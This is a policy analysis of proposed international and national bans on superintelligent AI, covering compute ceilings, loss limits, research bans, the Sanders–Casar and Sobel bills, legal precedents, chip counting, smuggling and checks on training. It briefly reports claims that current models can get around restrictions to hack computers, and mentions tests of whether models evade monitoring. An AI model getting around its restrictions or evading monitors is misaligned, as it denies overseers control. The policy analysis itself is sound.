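The bottom row shows what would happen if the threefold rate doubled in speed, so that each year brought two years' worth of gains. There are signs that AI progress as a whole has sped up by about that much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on its index of AI abilities rising almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an independent evaluator, found a further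 acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the change is probably due to AI doing some of the research.

These figures measure abilities, which also rise when companies buy more chips, so they don't give a new rate for algorithms alone.

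All these rates come from years when AI research was legal and well funded. A ban on algorithm research should slow them, if governments can enforce it. But a ceiling starts to lose its margin of safety as soon as drafters choose it, and MIRI chose its ceiling in 2025. At a rate of threefold a year, a government would have to lower the ceiling to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the same margin at the end of 2026.

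### A limit on prediction error

OpenAI's proposal avoids some of this decay. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

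Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so a limit on loss would cover efficiency gains that a FLOP limit misses. It is also easier to apply than a test of abilities, since developers can measure loss during a training run and stop when it reaches the limit.

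They might reach such a limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and under five months at the new one.

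This does not mean algorithms are improving seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the sudden bend in the graph, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

A limit on loss has a serious gap, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer compares loss with scores on an index of abilities. IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

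| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that companies would respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

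Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because OpenAI gave it access to the same test data and both companies use the same tokens.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. These might help companies that want to slow down together. But a ban has to work on developers who want to get round it, and a FLOP limit that counts reinforcement learning is harder for them to cheat. Inspectors could still use loss as a check. If an approved training run reached a lower loss than its size and declared methods could explain, they would have reason to suspect the developer was using forbidden research.

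### What a line drawn in 2025 can still do

The MIRI draft lets people run existing models, which was reasonable if the models of 2025 were safe to run. Scher and colleagues warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once a model could automate much of AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun.

A ban that began now would still prevent larger training runs. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the ceiling of 10^24 in a little over four years, or in about two if it fell ninefold a year. The limit would therefore give governments some time before anyone could legally train new models as capable as today's, and would also delay more capable ones.

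But today's models would still exist, and a developer could do three things with them:

- Run them. Thousands of copies of a strong model could work on better training methods using chips that the treaty allows. The ban on research would presumably apply to them, but an inspector would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming.
- Copy them. Once the weights are public, or stolen, governments cannot recall them.
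- Improve them. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP of further training in 15 days without permission. If they are hidden, they can reach the banned level of 10^23 in about five months.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much a model can gain from further training when pretraining quality stays roughly the same. OpenAI has not said how many operations that further training took, so it is hard to judge whether a limit of 10^23 operations is low enough. The limit would also have to apply to the total of successive runs on the same model, or a developer could split one large run into many small ones.

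Governments could close part of this gap by treating the strongest unpublished models as restricted equipment. Companies could keep offering them to the public from monitored data centres, but could not use them for AI research or move the weights elsewhere. Published models would remain a problem, and every strong model released before the treaty began would make it worse. Miotti's ban on possession would make copies of these models illegal, but finding them would mean searching private computers.

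### The cost to ordinary science and business

A low limit affects many people who have no interest in ASI. The cluster rule applies to every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather, and to a university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over the internet. Many companies already rent computing that way, but a hospital that cannot let patient records leave the building would find it harder.

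The burden is heavier for anyone who wants to train a medium-sized model. A German carmaker planning a training run of 10^23 FLOP, for example, would have to submit its code, open its data to supervised inspection and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version of the text, would have let developers go ahead with such a run if they had reported it in advance and the agency had not replied after 30 days.

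The later draft allows exceptions. The technical body could approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, or presume that smaller ones are acceptable. That would help with known applications, but the whitelist would still delay a team that invented a better way to read medical scans and needed more than 10^22 FLOP to train it, because the same method might also improve general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to clarify that it excludes obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

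These burdens would grow if governments lowered the limits to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the level at which developers need permission would have to fall from 10^22 to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 13 hours. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, so a scientist with a single H100 would need to register it.

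Inspectors could not enforce a limit like that. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 chips is already a compromise between what is safe and what inspectors can find. Lowering it much further would burden scientists who registered their chips and do little to stop anyone who hid them, so the ban also has to slow the improvement of algorithms.

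## Outlawing research and punishing violations

Improving algorithms can take far less equipment than training a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at half speed would do that many operations in three days, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to get permission for this.

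Work like this makes a limit on computation less effective, usually gradually but sometimes suddenly, as with the transformer. It might one day lead to AI that needs so few chips that inspectors couldn't find them. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research too.

Limits on chips would hold back some of this research without any further law. Many ideas do well in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. A research ban therefore matters most for work that people can do with a few chips or on paper.

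### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article VIII of the draft creates a legal category called restricted research. It covers work that advances AI towards ASI and work that would defeat the inspectors:

- Research on frontier AI and on making general-purpose AI more capable.
- Possibly, research on designing better AI chips.
- Research that endangers verification, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites.

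The draft divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which researchers could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which nobody could do. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow, though they expect that the list might grow.

The duties of each state are in *Article IX*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. Every government would set up an agency, or give an existing one the power, to do three jobs:

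- Keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them what is forbidden.
- Impose penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence and are heavy enough to deter, under new laws if necessary.
- Run a secure system for reporting and containing forbidden discoveries that people make by accident.

International inspectors could also interview researchers and place auditors in risky organisations.

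The draft does not define the offences or set penalties. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. But one state might choose ten years in prison and another a fine, and researchers could move to the more lenient state. The Chemical Weapons Convention also leaves its members to write their own criminal laws, and more than twenty years after it took effect, dozens still had incomplete laws.

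The rule on accidental discoveries deals with a real problem, since someone trying to compress medical scans might stumble on a much cheaper way to train any model. Article IX does not promise immunity to people who report such a discovery, and without immunity many would keep quiet. The reports would also gather the most useful forbidden methods in one office, and covert projects would want to steal them.

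### ASI as a crime against humanity

A footnote to Article IX suggests that states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, sets out that law.

This would have some practical advantages. The Statute puts no time limit on prosecution, and people accused of crimes against humanity cannot use a superior's orders as a defence. Ordinary criminal law is little threat to the staff of a state's covert project, because their government will not prosecute them while it wants the work done. They might worry more about a trial under a later government. Scher similarly suggests that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to take part in a covert project, even under orders.

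The present definition of crimes against humanity does not fit forbidden AI research. It covers acts such as murder and enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians by people who know about the attack. Someone who builds artificial superintelligence in the hope of curing cancer is not knowingly attacking anyone. A workable offence would have to punish recklessness or the forbidden work itself.

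The United States and China have not joined the Court either, and an amendment to its list of crimes binds only the members that accept it. Most frontier developers work in those two countries, so the new crime would have little effect unless both governments wrote it into their own law.

### Restricting who may read the research

Dobrev's *Initiative for Responsible Approach to Artificial Intelligence* focuses on controlling who can read AI research, to keep AI out of the hands of criminals and terrorists. Researchers could submit papers to an international agency, whose reviewers would judge how dangerous each paper was and set an access level that determined who could read it. Research that had the agency's permission would continue, and the results would accumulate among people with clearance, so the scheme offers little protection if those people build ASI.

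Dobrev does not say that researchers must submit their papers, so anyone impatient could publish elsewhere. Compulsory review would be an enormous job, since one AI conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Reviewers would also make mistakes. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a reviewer would have had little reason to keep it secret.

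Biologists have tried something similar. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Officials struggled to find a practical way to share the details with only the scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice a few months later, and journals published both papers in full.

Dobrev would also abolish patents on AI, to slow the race between companies. But inventors have to publish an invention to patent it, so without patents, companies would keep more of their methods secret, from inspectors as well as from criminals.

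### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, having already changed its main definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, had defined ASI as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing chatbots arguably meet that test.

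*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change helps, but a court might still have to decide which humans to compare a system with, since a model can beat the average adult at a task and lose to a specialist.

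The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Officials could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

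Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with the offence. A company could also face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve.

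In November the bill was still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies support it. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump had told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

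Even if the bill passed, its prohibitions would apply to AI systems, so a mathematician who published a better training method after a few small experiments would probably not break them. The MIRI draft is meant to close this gap.

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would ban systems companies already use. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. They also said that models can get around restrictions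 to hack into computers, another trait on the list.

This objection looks right for the strongest models. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A defence lawyer might argue that a model automates research only if it does all of it, and that people still do part of the work, but would struggle to persuade a court that this speedup was not great acceleration. A weaker chatbot that could neither hack nor do research would probably be legal.

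The sponsors may want this result. In a statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI". But because the bill bans possession, a company would have to remove the ability from its models or get rid of them. Probably no one could remove a model's skill at AI research without also ruining its ability to program. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by leaving existing models in use.

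Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments already restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens on this basis, and it would be impossible to punish the builders of ASI after it had killed everyone.

The complaint about recklessness is stronger. People are reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. The sponsors have already announced that today's models have the forbidden traits, so executives at every frontier company could face prosecution the day the law took effect. Congress could fix much of this by giving companies time to comply and adopting a measurable definition, such as the share of research tasks that a model completes without help. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would need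 a measurable definition even more, because the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace or get round the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

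This avoids any comparison with human intelligence. It could cover a specialised hacking system that is worse than a child at everything else, which may be sensible for a security law. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do, which is difficult to test safely.

The two bills also use "precursor" differently. In the American bill, it means a trait of a system. Mondaq describes the British precursors as resources or inputs that someone could use to develop ASI, which the authorities would monitor and restrict. On that reading, a training algorithm might count as a precursor, and the British law could apply to research before anyone had built a forbidden system. It would also give officials wide discretion over ordinary computer science.

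The bill would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It would apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though the company could move the forbidden work abroad.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

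In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that ControlAI has shared another draft with US congressional offices in both parties. The draft would ban ASI but let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness.

### Can a government forbid publication?

A ban on research would face its hardest legal test in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids someone to publish instead of punishing them afterwards. A treaty would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to avoid the Constitution.

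The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called restricted data, which covers information about making nuclear weapons and the material for them. The information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government, so lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United States can get life in prison. In the early 1970s officials applied the category to KMS, a private company with its own ideas for using lasers to produce fusion, and let it continue only under a contract with secrecy rules.

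A democracy can keep a whole field of knowledge under legal control for decades, as happened with nuclear research. But the government had paid for most of that research, and the scientists had accepted secrecy as a condition of their jobs. AI researchers work in private companies and universities worldwide and have already published much of what a covert project would need.

The government used the nuclear law against the press in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had used public sources and interviews to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge, worried that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, ordered the magazine not to print it. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so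 no higher court decided whether the law can cover ideas that a citizen works out independently.

The case suggests that an American judge might well block a paper explaining how to build ASI if the government could show that the danger was as grave and direct. The government would find this harder to show for a method that saves 5% of the computation in a training run, though a hundred such methods together would be very dangerous. The order also brought *The Progressive*'s article much publicity and could not stop someone else from publishing the same ideas.

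Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for a ban. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it or put it online. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program. A district judge ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeal panel agreed in 1999. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not rule out all restrictions on it.

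Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991. Investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years but never brought charges. Supporters printed the code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. A useful AI training method might fit on a few pages, so it would be even easier to smuggle.

These cases suggest that an American ban would be on safer legal ground if it forbade experiments, funding and employment rather than papers and lectures. Congress could also require people who take grants or jobs in controlled research to let officials review their papers before publication. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld this kind of agreement in a case involving a former CIA officer. Theorists without such grants or jobs could still publish freely, so some algorithmic progress would continue in the open.

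### Would prison deter researchers?

He Jiankui is the best-known recent example of a scientist imprisoned for forbidden research. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty. The team used forged ethics papers, and several foreign scientists who knew of the plan did not alert the authorities. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

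A guideline without penalties did not deter this team. In the five years after the sentence, nobody publicly reported another such birth. The sentence may have deterred others, or they may have hidden their work better. The project came to light largely because its leader wanted the credit, but a company or an army could benefit from a powerful AI while keeping it secret. The leader also returned to research after leaving prison in 2022, so a short sentence may only interrupt a career.

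Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If inspectors caught one offender in twenty, a 20-year sentence would mean an average of one year in prison per offender, and someone who hoped to become immensely rich or save the world might take that risk.

Most AI researchers are not like that, and investors and large companies have more to lose. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the estimate speculative. Suppose that progress is proportional to effort, and that at full effort the computation needed for a given job falls threefold a year. The computation needed then falls by a factor of 3^(effort × years), where effort is a fraction of its full level. Over five years, that factor is 3^5, or 243, at full effort and 3^0.5,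 or about 1.7, at a tenth of the effort.

| Effort left | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Time for 16 H100s, after 5 years, to do a job that first took 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 243-fold | 59,000-fold | 6 days |
| 30% | 5.2-fold | 27-fold | 9 months |
| 10% | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 years |
| 1% | 1.06-fold | 1.1-fold | 3.8 years |

If Scher's guess is right, the fixed ceiling in the MIRI draft would last for a decade or more. Even in the 30% row, where the ban deters far fewer people than Scher expects, the result is much better than with no ban. That makes the research ban one of the most valuable parts of the regime, if the assumption holds.

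Cutting research effort may slow progress less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ten times as many people may make progress only about three times as fast. If so, cutting effort to a tenth would leave about a third of the speed, and the gain over five years would be 5.7-fold. Progress also comes in jumps, which a small group can produce. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and one advance as large as the transformer would be worth more than five years of progress at the rate in the 10% row.

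The people who continued banned research might be unusually able or have a government behind them. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. A covert project might need to recruit only a few of them. The notes to Article IX mention the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. Offering good jobs to 150 people would be cheap, and it might deter more of them than the threat of prison would.

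Progress could also slow by more than the loss of effort alone would cause, because people working in secret cannot hold conferences, compare results openly or easily test their ideas on thousands of chips.

The biggest doubt comes from AI itself, which may soon do most AI research. Prison deters people, but one person willing to break the law could run many copies of a strong model. Scher points out that AIs are much harder to find than human researchers, though watching them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. The 1–10% estimate might be reasonable for human effort but far too low once research by AIs is included.

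### Harm to science and to safety research

Some of the research a ban would cover is meant to make AI safer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to start a commercial boom. An official reviewing the project beforehand could reasonably have classed it either as alignment research or as a way to make general-purpose AI more capable. Research on how models work internally is also hard to classify, because someone who understands why a model fails may also see how to improve it.

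The ban would also hurt other sciences. Statisticians study how to learn from limited data, and mathematicians look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in training AI. These researchers may have no interest in ASI, but if a reckless mistake could mean 20 years in prison, their universities' lawyers would tell them to avoid any work that might be illegal. The law would therefore stop much more research than it prohibited.

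Governments could reduce this harm by giving researchers a binding answer on whether their work is allowed before they start. The domestic agency in Article IX could give these answers, and Scher suggests that officials review plans for controlled research in advance. To be useful, the answers would have to come within weeks and protect anyone who relied on them. The agency would also need reviewers who understood frontier AI. Only a few thousand to tens of thousands of people in the world do, and many of them would have just lost their jobs because of the ban.

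## Counting AI chips and checking what they are used for

Officials can review research only when somebody tells them about it. Chips are much harder to hide, so the detailed proposals rely mainly on controlling chips. Under the MIRI draft, governments would find the existing chips, move them into monitored sites, track new ones from the factory, check what the declared chips are used for, and refuse to supply chips to states outside the agreement.

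### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later Epoch study implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reported that about 60 large sites had the capacity of 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, although some of those sites were unfinished.

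The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, 50 million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026, but it could easily be wrong by 10 million.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so these five companies' records would cover most of the count. The records would not show who was using the chips, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

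### Finding the existing chips

The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit. They would register each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

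Outsiders can already find the largest sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity.

Epoch's November study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, used satellite photographs to estimate the site's electrical power, but relied on Huawei's sales to estimate its chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains the method. The analysts counted and measured the cooling units in the photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred the power from that. They then compared this figure with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators. They concluded that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

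Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses the photographs to date the opening of each building, citing parked cars and the blur of turning fans. But its chip count assumes that the racks are about 76% full, a figure reported for the whole district. Full racks would add the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, enough to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Inspectors can use satellite photographs to decide where to go, but someone still has to count the chips.

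For smaller sites, governments would have to use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. These records may not match. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. An inspector would need to find out whether some or all of the gap has an innocent explanation.

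Many chips would also be in transit or waiting to be installed on the day of the count. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chips can take weeks or months to start work after delivery. If the average delay is one month and the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, about 4 million H100-equivalents are in warehouses, lorries and unfinished data centres at any time. Inspectors would therefore need access to server assemblers and shippers from the first day.

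### Guarding the declared sites

Under the MIRI draft, an inspection team should be able to reach a declared site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report good chips as scrap and sell them.

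Inspectors would first check that the building matched its plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the IAEA's practice of visiting nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. A hidden room in a data centre could hold an undeclared cluster that shares the declared cluster's power supply.

After that, the simplest safeguard is joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as highly feasible within two years. Most data centres already have fences and cameras, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras.

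Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, with 10 days to declare sites of more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for sites above 10,000. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Most AI chips come from a type of production line that perhaps two or three TSMC plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

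Inspectors could therefore count chips at a few factories and follow them through testing and assembly to a declared data centre. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by the large amount of high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The MIRI draft would halt production at any factory inspectors could not monitor and let the two leading governments limit the number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

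The system is weakest where a factory doesn't know its real customer or where a government protects the factory. TSMC made 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, that ended up with Huawei despite American restrictions. SemiAnalysis calculates that they were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B chips and about a million of the larger 910C. An inspector who only counted dies leaving the factory would have missed that they went to Huawei, so the tracking has to continue until someone installs the chips.

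China's own industry is still small. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The figure for 2026 is under 4%, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

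China therefore could not quickly replace foreign chips if it left the agreement. But if Nvidia sold 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, even 4% of its output would be 800,000, so Chinese factories would need the same monitoring as TSMC's.

### Smuggling and exports

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Even sales of the machines between members would need the consent of both leading governments. The rules would be stricter for the machines because a factory can go on producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

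American export controls on China show how well such rules work without inspectors in the receiving country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many chips dealers in China were selling. The two results, about 530,000 and 700,000, broadly agree, but they depend on guesses, because nobody knows whether investigators discover 10% of the smuggling or 80%. CNAS (2025) had earlier used the second method to estimate that about 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, with a range of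 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Smugglers use fairly ordinary methods. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many on to China. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes shell companies and fake compliance audits, and C4ADS (2026) found chips arriving through universities and South-East Asian ports.

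Penalties have not stopped the trade. Fortune (2026) reported that American officials announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in a year. Of that, $252 million was a single penalty against Applied Materials for shipping chip-making equipment worth $126 million to China through a Korean subsidiary.

These results are probably worse than an agreement would achieve, because selling the banned chips is legal inside China and its government has no reason to help American investigators. If China joined, its police could raid the same dealers. But the results are a fair guide to what would happen if a member cheated or a rich country stayed outside the agreement.

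Controls on chips don't stop people from using them over the internet. ServerNews reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies check who is renting their chips. The MIRI draft would let outsiders keep renting chips in member states under monitoring, or ban this if necessary.

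### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

The ban would allow running an existing chatbot but not training a better one, and both may use the same chips in the same building. Inspectors have several ways to tell the two uses apart, some much closer to being ready than others.

**Inspectors on site.** Governments could start on-site inspections now. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Inspectors and cameras can show that nobody has removed or rewired the chips, but not which program is running, although measurements of power, heat and network traffic give some clues.

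An operator would declare which programs ran on which chips and for how long. Cloud companies already collect some of this information about their customers. The declared work would have to account for all the time the chips were running, because otherwise an operator could leave out a forbidden job.

An operator could describe a forbidden job as a legal one, so inspectors would repeat some of the work. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the declared computation from the first on a trusted computer, and check that the result matches the second. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

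Checking how chips were used by repeating their computations still needs development. Small rounding differences between chips can change the result even when the operator has reported the computation honestly, so inspectors would have to know how much difference to allow. To repeat a chatbot's answers, they would also need its users' conversations.

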